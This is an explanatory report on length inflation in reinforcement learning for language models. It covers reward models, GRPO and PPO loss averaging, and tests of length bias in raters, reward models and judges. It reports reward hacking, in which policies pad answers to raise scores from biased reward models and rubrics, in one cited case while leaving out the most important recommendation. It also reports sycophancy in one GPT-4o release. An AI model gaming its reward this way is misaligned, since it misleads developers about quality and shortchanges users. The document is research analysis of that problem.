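# Length inflation from rewards that favour longer answers, and length budgets in the reward

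## How answers are scored in training, and what length inflation is

Length inflation occurs when a language model's answers get longer during training without a matching gain in quality. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If longer answers tend to score higher, the model's answers tend to grow. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for both wordy chat replies and overlong reasoning on mathematics problems. One common remedy is a length budget, which is an explicit limit, target or penalty for length in the training objective.

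Length inflation is harmful partly because longer answers take more work to generate and more time to read. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one, and the unit in which this literature counts length), so an answer twice as long takes roughly twice the work to generate. Length inflation also misleads developers who use the score to guide their decisions, because a score that rises only through length looks like progress when there is none. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, calls this a "length-confound", an apparent gain in quality that is mostly a gain in length.

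### One training step

Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and later use reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides most of the training after fine-tuning into two parts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods fit the model to people's preferences, which Lambert says largely concern style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

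OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop for ChatGPT. Developers give the model a prompt, it writes responses, they rate the responses, and they update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. An update changes the probabilities that the policy assigns to each next token, but does not include the reason an answer scored well. If the best-rated answer was accurate, courteous and long, all three features become more likely. Only repetition over many prompts separates the features that earn reward from those that accompanied them by chance.

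### Where the score comes from

People cannot rate every answer that training requires. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, released about 65,000 human comparisons, but its training ran through a million summaries. Training therefore uses a reward model, which is a model trained on preferences to give any answer one numerical score.

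A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The labels can come from sources other than hired raters. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. The first contained human ratings, the second was labelled using upvotes on a technical question site, and the third paired answers that a model had written under prompts designed to produce a good and a bad version.

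To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $R(x,y_1)$ and $R(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so choosing an answer because it was thorough counts the same as choosing it because it looked thorough.

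Developers can also prompt a language model, without special training on pairs, to score an answer or pick the better of two. A model used this way is called a judge. A rubric splits the judgement into a list of weighted criteria, which the judge checks one by one. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give three points for the right dose, two for a warning about interactions and one for plain wording, and the total becomes the reward.

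Some tasks can be scored without judgement. A mathematics problem has an answer key and a programming task can have a test suite, so the reward can be 1 if the answer matches the key or passes the tests and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). This report calls this a checkable reward, though the usual term in the literature is verifiable reward.

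Reward models, judges and rubrics give graded rewards on a continuous or nearly continuous scale, and almost any difference between two answers, including length, can change the score. A right-or-wrong check is much less sensitive to length, because a wrong answer scores zero whether it has ten words or two thousand. Answers still get longer under checkable rewards. According to Li and colleagues, this happens because a longer chain of reasoning can slightly raise the chance of a correct solution, so the policy keeps adding to it.

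Developers often combine several rewards, or add terms to a main reward to steer behaviour. The result is called a shaped reward, and a length budget is usually one of these added terms. Added terms can have unintended effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This version was noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including this signal, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

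### From score to update

Whether an update should reinforce an answer depends on how its score compares with what the policy usually earns. A score of 7 is good if the policy usually earns 5 but poor if it usually earns 9. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the answer's score minus the average score the algorithm compares it to. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

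Most of the early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the policy's expected reward, and measures the advantage against that estimate. It also divides each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that the objective gives no further gain for moving beyond that range on a single batch of answers.

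*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a variant that has since become common: group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It keeps the clipping and drops the value function. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

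Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards do not change the policy.

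Graded rewards behave differently because ties are rare. If a reward model scores four answers at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, the advantages after division by the standard deviation range from about −1.34 to 1.34, the same as for scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23. The formula preserves each answer's relative standing within its group but discards the size of the differences.

Both algorithms usually include a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the probabilities of the starting model (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure). Stiennon and colleagues subtracted it from the reward:

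$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They said the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. GRPO normally puts the penalty directly into the training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward, as *DAPO* (2025) describes. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty.

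The penalty exists because a reward is only a stand-in for what developers want. Raising the reward by exploiting the difference between the two is called reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training policies with a range of values for $\beta$ and asking people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but people liked them less with stronger optimisation, and at the strongest levels the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. OpenAI's companion post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a summary of a young man's question about taking up gymnastics that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees" and ends in obscenities. Length is not the main problem with that summary. A policy can exploit any feature that the scorer overvalues, and length is an easy one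 to supply.

### Length bias, length inflation and length budgets

Length bias is the tendency of a scorer, whether a reward model, a judge or a human rater, to prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Researchers can test for it without training anything. Length inflation is growth in the length of the policy's answers, and it shows only over the course of training. Either can occur without the other. A biased judge that developers use only for a final evaluation does not lengthen the policy's answers, and the optimiser can lengthen them even when the scorer is unbiased. *OR Else* (2026) notes that earlier researchers traced one tendency towards longer responses to the way GRPO's objective is built, whatever the source of the reward.

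A reasoning model's output includes a long working-out before the visible answer. Many products hide or fold away this working-out. Excess length in the visible answer wastes the reader's attention, while excess reasoning wastes computation and waiting time and can be far larger. Findings about visible answers therefore don't automatically apply to reasoning, or the reverse. After 800 steps of ordinary GRPO training, a model tested by Li and colleagues averaged 12,885 tokens per problem on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest, and 5,788 on an easier set of problems. The chat-style answers that Singhal and colleagues studied averaged between 94 and 257 tokens after training.

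An increase in length does not by itself show length inflation, because longer answers can be better. The extra text may include a step that a shorter answer skipped or an exception that the reader needed, and Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be legitimate to optimise where it brings more information. To establish inflation, a study has to compare answers of similar length or use a measure of quality that does not itself favour length. Such a measure is hard to find. Singhal and colleagues used language models as simulated raters to compare models, and they warn that these raters may have a length bias of their own.

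A length budget can be a hard cap, a target length or a penalty that grows with every token. Many budgets use gating, which applies the length term only to answers that succeed, so that a policy cannot earn reward by giving short wrong answers. The usual measure of a budget's effect is the compression rate, the percentage by which the budget shortens answers compared with training without one.

### Early sightings, 2020 to 2022

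In its 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the influence of length on quality, and defined the task as writing the best summary under 48 tokens. It reported that labelers still tended to prefer longer summaries within this range and that the models "converged to the longest allowable length".

People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% of the time after the researchers controlled for length, so most of the advantage remained. Length accounted for a larger share, about a third, of the gap between this model and one of the same size trained only on example summaries. Whether that share counts as inflation depends on what a summary is for. Stiennon and colleagues regarded the trade-off between brevity and coverage as part of the task, with no single right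 length.

They also found that the reward model preferred longer summaries more strongly than the raters did. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the versions. Across all edits, the larger reward model chose the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for people. When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. A hidden advantage in the longer text is unlikely to explain this gap, because every edit was meant to improve the summary.

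WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions with the help of a web browser. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) does not report that outputs grew longer, although Singhal and colleagues list it among the works that had noticed this. Singhal and colleagues did see growth when they trained a different model on WebGPT's published comparisons. Its average answer went from 100 tokens to 230, and nearly all of the gain in reward came with the added length. WebGPT's instructions to raters may have contributed. They listed five criteria in descending order of priority, with additional helpful information third and the amount of irrelevant information last, though raters could move this last criterion up in extreme cases.

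When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, it listed as a limitation that the model was "often excessively verbose" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI gave no measurements, but attributed the verbosity to over-optimisation and to a bias in the training data, since the people who ranked answers preferred longer ones that looked more comprehensive.

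## Why a reward that tracks length makes answers longer

Suppose that a scorer rates an answer partly on its quality $q_i$ and partly on its length $L_i$ in tokens:

$$r_i = q_i + bL_i$$

Here $b$ is the scorer's length bias, the extra score that one more token adds when quality stays the same. In real scorers this bias isn't constant. A reward model might favour length only up to 400 tokens, or for legal questions but not for recipes. The linear version still shows how a small bias in the scores makes answers steadily longer.

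### From a biased score to longer answers

Putting this score into GRPO's formula for the advantage gives

$$A_i = \frac{(q_i - \bar q) + b\,(L_i - \bar L)}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + b^2\sigma_L^2 + 2b\,\sigma_{qL}}}$$

Bars mark group averages, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of quality and length, and $\sigma_{qL}$ is their covariance. The covariance is positive when the longer answers in the group also tend to be the better ones. Li and colleagues derive the same expression for a length term that developers add deliberately, and point out that the length part can determine the direction of the update even when quality hardly differs within the group.

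In the following group of four answers, quality falls as length rises, and $b = 0.001$.

| Quality | Length (tokens) | Score | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.80 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.55 | 300 | 0.85 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 0.90 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 0.45 | 500 | 0.95 | −1.34 | +1.34 |

The bias reverses the whole ranking, so the update reinforces the worst answer most and suppresses the best one most. The reversal happens when $b$ passes 0.0005, because quality in this group drops by 0.0005 per token. At $b = 0.0004$ the advantages are exactly what quality alone would give, and at $b = 0.0006$ they are exactly reversed. The ranking reverses all at once because the answers in this example are evenly spaced. In an ordinary group, answers change places one by one as $b$ grows.

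It takes one more step to get from advantages to longer answers. *IAPO* (2026), a paper on making reasoning use fewer tokens, proves that for a small change to the policy, the change in expected length equals the covariance between an answer's length and the change in its log-probability. If the update raises each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, then expected length rises whenever length and score have a positive covariance. In the linear model that covariance has two parts:

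$$\text{Cov}(L, r) = \text{Cov}(L, q) + b\,\text{Var}(L)$$

The first part is the change in length that the developer should want, since it follows quality, and the second part is inflation. In the example, the first is −6.25 and the second is +12.5, so answers get longer even though quality alone would shorten them. An update that shifts each log-probability by a tenth of the advantage would raise the expected length from 350 tokens to about 361.

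The next group of answers comes from a policy that writes slightly more, and it is scored the same way. Only length relative to the rest of the group matters, so a 400-token answer that was long at the start later becomes average and gets no advantage from its length. Answers keep growing until extra length lowers quality enough to cancel the bias, the score stops rising with length, the answers reach a length cap, or they stop varying in length.

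### When quality ties, the size of the bias hardly matters

Now let all four answers have a quality of 0.50. With $b = 0.001$ the scores are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. With a bias a hundred times smaller they are 0.502, 0.503, 0.504 and 0.505. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 in both cases, because $b$ appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{b\,(L_i - \bar L)}{b\,\sigma_L} = \frac{L_i - \bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

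Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves a general version of this for any small term added to a task reward when every attempt in the group fails. The result holds only if the added term accounts for most of the remaining spread in the group and that spread is well above the tiny constant (typically one millionth) that the software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Wang tested the claim on agents doing simulated household tasks, with an added reward for predicting what they would observe next. Across a tenfold range of coefficients, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and the success rate ended at 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to the level reached without the added term.

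Wang's term did not involve length, but Yu (2026) ran a similar test with a length penalty in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*. If all the answers in a group are wrong and the penalty alone spreads their scores between −0.30 and −0.05, the division stretches the advantages to about ±1.4. Without the division, they span only about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 for a group that mixes right and wrong answers. After 40 steps on grade-school mathematics, ordinary GRPO cut accuracy from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs. One run without the division kept it at 72%.

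Yu also reversed the sign in a single run, so that the longest wrong answer scored best. Accuracy ended at 74%, with no collapse. Yu's explanation is that cutting an answer short removes the solution, while padding leaves it intact. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss padding.

Graded rewards make near-ties common. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models the score as true quality plus random noise and shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise when answers are close in quality. With a learned reward model, dropping the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a model, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and from 48.7% to 52.6% after a correction for length. Dropping it made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. A length bias should do more harm than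 noise of the same size, because the bias pushes the same way every time, while noise partly averages out across prompts.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often a length budget flips the sign of an answer's advantage. They took stored groups of answers and multiplied each score by a factor that depended on length. The sign flipped for 11.73% of answers under graded rewards, but for only 0.30% after they converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Their budget favoured short answers, but graded rewards are just as fragile when the factor favours long ones.

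### Where the correlation comes from

Part of the correlation is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which usually increases with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer repeated three times lost to the original, as did answers full of broad, unrelated detail, which suggests that the judge's preferences depended more on information than on token count.

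This makes $b$ hard to determine, because whether extra information counts as quality depends on who is asking. Hu and colleagues give the example of a request to decide whether a tweet is offensive, where GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of context and nuance but people preferred the shorter answer.

A reward model can also inherit a lean from its preference data. Suppose raters choose between two answers according to the difference in quality plus $c$ times the difference in length:

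$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_1 - q_2) + c(L_1 - L_2)]}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $q + cL$. Even a reward model that fits the data perfectly will therefore have a length bias of $b = c$. The raters' preference for length can be too small to notice. If $c = 0.002$, they pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens. When answers are equally good, GRPO turns this small preference into full-sized advantages. The reward model can also exaggerate the raters' preference, as OpenAI's summarisation reward model did when it judged edits that shortened a summary.

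Rubrics produce the correlation for a different reason: every extra claim is another chance to meet a criterion. If each claim has a 5% chance of satisfying a given criterion, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims meets that criterion about 40% of the time, one with 20 claims 64%, and one with 40 claims 87%. Each further claim adds less than the one before, but it can lower the score only if the rubric also lists things to avoid. The effect is therefore stronger when more of the rubric's weight goes to things to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that required something to be present, while criteria that required something to be absent showed almost no relationship with length.

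*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a specific item from the checklist, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised it by 22.7 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore leave out the most important recommendation and still increase its reward by adding other material.

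### Why a KL penalty slows the drift without removing its cause

When training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q/\beta}\; e^{bL/\beta}$$

The last factor is the length bias. With $b = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 100 tokens multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7. Doubling $\beta$ reduces this to about 1.65, but it weakens the effect of quality in the same proportion. No value of $\beta$ removes the length factor and keeps the quality factor, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not why. The formula also assumes that the reward keeps its original scale. GRPO normalises the reward, normally without including the penalty. On prompts whose answers tie on quality, the penalty therefore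 has to counteract a full-sized length advantage, however small $b$ is.

The clinical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fit this account. At $\beta = 0.04$, the policy's answers regained their appropriateness, judged by physician-written criteria, but only because the policy had nearly stopped learning. Its rubric score and answer length also moved back towards those of the untrained model.

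Penalties that add up over tokens may favour short answers. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small reasoning model on four problems that it could not solve. Every answer earned the same reward, so only the KL penalty drove the update. Answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, and the researchers suggest this was probably because short answers incur less of the penalty. This effect opposes length inflation, but its strength is unrelated to the size of the scorer's bias.

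### A second cause: averaging the loss over tokens

Answers can also lengthen when the reward takes no account of length at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced this to a division in the GRPO objective. For the first update on a fresh batch, when clipping has no effect, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

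The inner sum is the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability. The standard policy gradient multiplies it by the advantage $A_i$ alone. GRPO also divides by $L_i$, which is equivalent to using $A_i / L_i$ as the advantage.

When each answer's advantage is divided by its length, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 has a per-token weight of 0.0173 at 100 tokens and 0.00173 at 1,000. Training therefore reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 has a per-token weight of −0.0058 at 100 tokens and −0.00058 at 1,000, so training suppresses long wrong answers less than short ones. As a result, the policy drifts towards short correct answers and long wrong ones.

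Developers have a reason to divide the loss by answer length. *VL Norm* (2025) shows that the random variation in an answer's gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, and suggests that GRPO's division was meant to keep training stable. The practice is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divide the loss by answer length, although the published PPO objective does not. They suspect that programmers copied the division from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. If so, some of the length growth in earlier PPO experiments with reward models may have come from the code rather than the reward model.

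For PPO, Fatemi and colleagues give a separate derivation. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token from changes in the value function's estimate, $V$. The reward $r$ arrives only at the last of $T$ tokens. Let $\delta_k$ be the surprise at token $k$, meaning the change in the estimate plus any reward received there. The advantage of token $t$ is a discounted sum of that surprise and all later ones:

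$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\lambda$ is usually 0.95. Adding up the advantages of all the tokens, each surprise $\delta_k$ appears with a total weight of $1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^k$, which levels off at $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20. The last surprise is $R = r - V(s_{T-1})$, the reward minus the final estimate. If all the earlier surprises are no larger than $\epsilon$, dividing the sum by $T$ gives an average loss proportional to

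$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

For a wrong answer with $R = -1$, the main term is 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000. Training lowers the loss, so it favours long wrong answers over short ones. For correct answers the signs reverse, and training favours short ones. The error term is a worst-case bound that does not shrink with length, so it could exceed the main term in long answers. In the actual error, the earlier surprises are differences between neighbouring estimates, and most of them cancel when added together.

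With $\lambda = 1$, the weight on the last surprise is $T$, which cancels the division by $T$, so the main term no longer depends on length. But the error bound then grows with length, and Fatemi and colleagues advise against this setting because training becomes slow or unstable.

Their clearest test used PPO on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. Answers still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. A length bias in the reward can't explain this, because the reward never varied. When they trained on problems that the model could sometimes solve, answers became shorter as accuracy improved. Training on just eight such problems cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length over four benchmarks from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a gain on the science benchmark. Accuracy fell slightly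 on the three mathematics benchmarks.

The two papers disagree about GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues object that the sum over tokens grows with the length of the answer, as the divisor does, so the division alone does not establish a bias. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes the end-of-answer token less likely at that point, and a positive one makes it more likely. Their objection is fair for the size of the loss but weaker for the gradient, which contains the sum over tokens with or without the division, while the division changes $A_i$ to $A_i/L_i$. The end-token argument is also incomplete, since a negative advantage lowers the probability of every earlier token at which the answer continued.

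How much the averaging matters in GRPO depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two pushes roughly balance within a GRPO step, and that the bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts that answers will grow longer overall on hard training sets, where most answers are wrong, until the model can solve most of the problems. The effect also appears outside GRPO. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs with both right and wrong answers than with right ones alone.

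### Predictions that separate the two causes

A biased reward and an averaged loss can both make answers longer in the same training run. A rising length curve looks the same under either, but the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the reward tracks length | If averaging the loss is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the length bias from the score and keep the optimiser | Growth stops | Growth continues |
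| Divide the loss by a constant instead of by answer length | Growth continues | Growth stops |
| Compare good and bad answers | Both lengthen | Bad answers lengthen, good ones shorten |
| Compare hard and easy prompts | Growth on both, strongest where qualities tie | Growth on hard prompts, shortening on easy ones |
| Pick the highest-scoring of several answers, with no training | The chosen answers are longer than average | No effect on length |

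Liu and colleagues ran a version of the second test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, once with GRPO and once with a variant called Dr. GRPO that divides by a constant. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and left wrong answers much shorter on the benchmarks. Answers still lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so averaging was not the only cause. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of averaging. This second change would matter a great deal with a graded reward, because it also shrinks the length advantages on tied prompts.

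There is little evidence on the third test. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens while right ones stayed at 212. The longer wrong answers fit the averaging explanation, but the change is small and was measured on only 100 problems.

A third mechanism complicates all these tests. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems where, for a given prompt, longer answers were on average slightly less likely to be correct. The covariance argument predicts that answers would get shorter, but GRPO lengthened them from 585 tokens to about 960 in ten steps, and to more than 2,000 by step 40.

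Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the probabilities of different answers cannot change independently, as the earlier step assumed. All answers share the network's weights, and a small change to those weights affects the output far more in some directions than in others. They split the covariance between length and reward into one contribution per direction, plus a remainder that the weights cannot influence. An ordinary gradient step multiplies each contribution by the model's sensitivity in that direction, which was 10 to 100 times higher in the leading direction than in most others. The leading direction happened to trigger longer reasoning, and after this weighting its positive contribution outweighed the many negative ones. When the prompt instead demanded a direct answer within 32 tokens, the most sensitive direction concerned formatting, and answers shrank from about 29 tokens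 to 8. The sensitivity-weighted sum, calculated before training, correctly predicted whether answers would get longer or shorter in all three settings they tried.

A correlation between length and score, measured before training, is therefore weak evidence about what training will do. The first two tests in the table give stronger evidence because they compare training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the score or only in the divisor.

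## Tests of whether raters, reward models and judges prefer longer answers

Many measurements of length bias come from static tests, in which researchers have a scorer rate existing answers without training a policy on its scores. These tests take so little compute that researchers can run them on dozens of scorers. Results from 2025 and 2026 differ on both the direction and the size of the bias, and several current reward models and at least one judge favour the shorter answer.

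The simplest test correlates scores with length across ordinary answers, but the correlation reflects both the length bias $b$ and any real advantage that longer answers have. A padding test measures $b$ more directly. Researchers make an answer wordier without improving it, then ask the scorer to choose between the two versions. However, the language model that writes the padding may add useful detail. Other tests hold correctness fixed and compare how often a scorer picks a right answer over a wrong one when the right answer is short and when it is long.

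### Human raters

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that human raters chose the longer answer in 59.78% of test pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-ranked conversations. These were ordinary answers, so the raters may have chosen the longer ones because they were better.

Controlled tests on people are less common. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it wordier, then rewrote the wordy version more plainly, so that both versions had traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair. The researchers ran similar tests for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features,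 the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People thus slightly disfavoured features that the reward model scored higher, although the averages do not isolate the effect of length.

Some of the padding in this experiment also added information. One plain answer lists three benefits of exercise, and its wordy counterpart adds a daily duration and an effect on stress hormones. Someone who picked the wordy version might have wanted those details. Still, the reward models favoured length more strongly than people did, as in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work.

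### Reward models

Cai and colleagues tested how much reward models depend on the prompt. They trained six models on OpenAssistant comparisons, then replaced every prompt in the test set with a blank or an unrelated prompt. Accuracy hardly changed. One small model was 63.9% accurate with the real prompts, 64.1% with blank ones and 64.4% with unrelated ones, and all six models picked the same answer as they had with the real prompt in at least 85% of cases. Always choosing the longer answer would have been nearly 60% accurate. A model can judge fluency and tone without the prompt too, so this result alone does not show that the models relied on length. However, their reward scores also rose almost linearly with answer length.

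Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, surveyed 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.29 in absolute value but varied widely, and some models favoured short answers. They also measured "gameability" in ten leading reward models as of August 2024 by asking five chatbots to answer normally, concisely and verbosely, then calculating how much each chatbot's win rate changed with the instruction. Eight of the ten reward models were clearly biased both on this measure and on a separate set of 17 length-bias pairs, where the best model got 14 right and the worst got none.

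Newer reward models can instead be biased against longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

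### Judges

Two audits seem to contradict each other. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had padded to about 2.8 times the length without adding facts. A judge's lean is the share of pairs where it chose the longer version minus the share where it chose the shorter. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, and correlated the difference in length with the verdict.

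| Judge | Lean towards the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The largest correlation among all 21 judges was about 0.010, and Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially over two generations of models. They caution that they used a single judging prompt, and they switched off the built-in reasoning of models that have it. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that a judge would resist padding. In the table, Llama 3.3 70B has the strongest lean towards padding and almost the lowest correlation, while Claude Sonnet 4 leans away from padding and has the highest correlation of the five. The correlation also depends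 on the quality of the longer answers in MT-Bench. If they are often better, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and if they are often worse, their lower quality could offset a judge's preference for length.

Soumik's sample is small. Claude's lean is a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance, whereas Llama's is 22. Soumik also prepared 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding could distinguish complete answers from truncated ones. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured complete answers but not padded ones, which is the pattern developers want.

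Bharadwaj and colleagues had earlier obtained less favourable results with a different set of padding pairs. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and length was one of the two features on which the judges differed most from people. Across their experiments, models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time.

Formatting complicates these comparisons because long answers often contain headings and lists. Four of Soumik's five judges preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content, and this preference was stronger than their preference for either longer or shorter answers. It reached +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik tried several remedies, including scoring rubrics, step-by-step reasoning and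 judging each pair in both orders, but none reduced the length bias in every judge.

### Correcting the reward model

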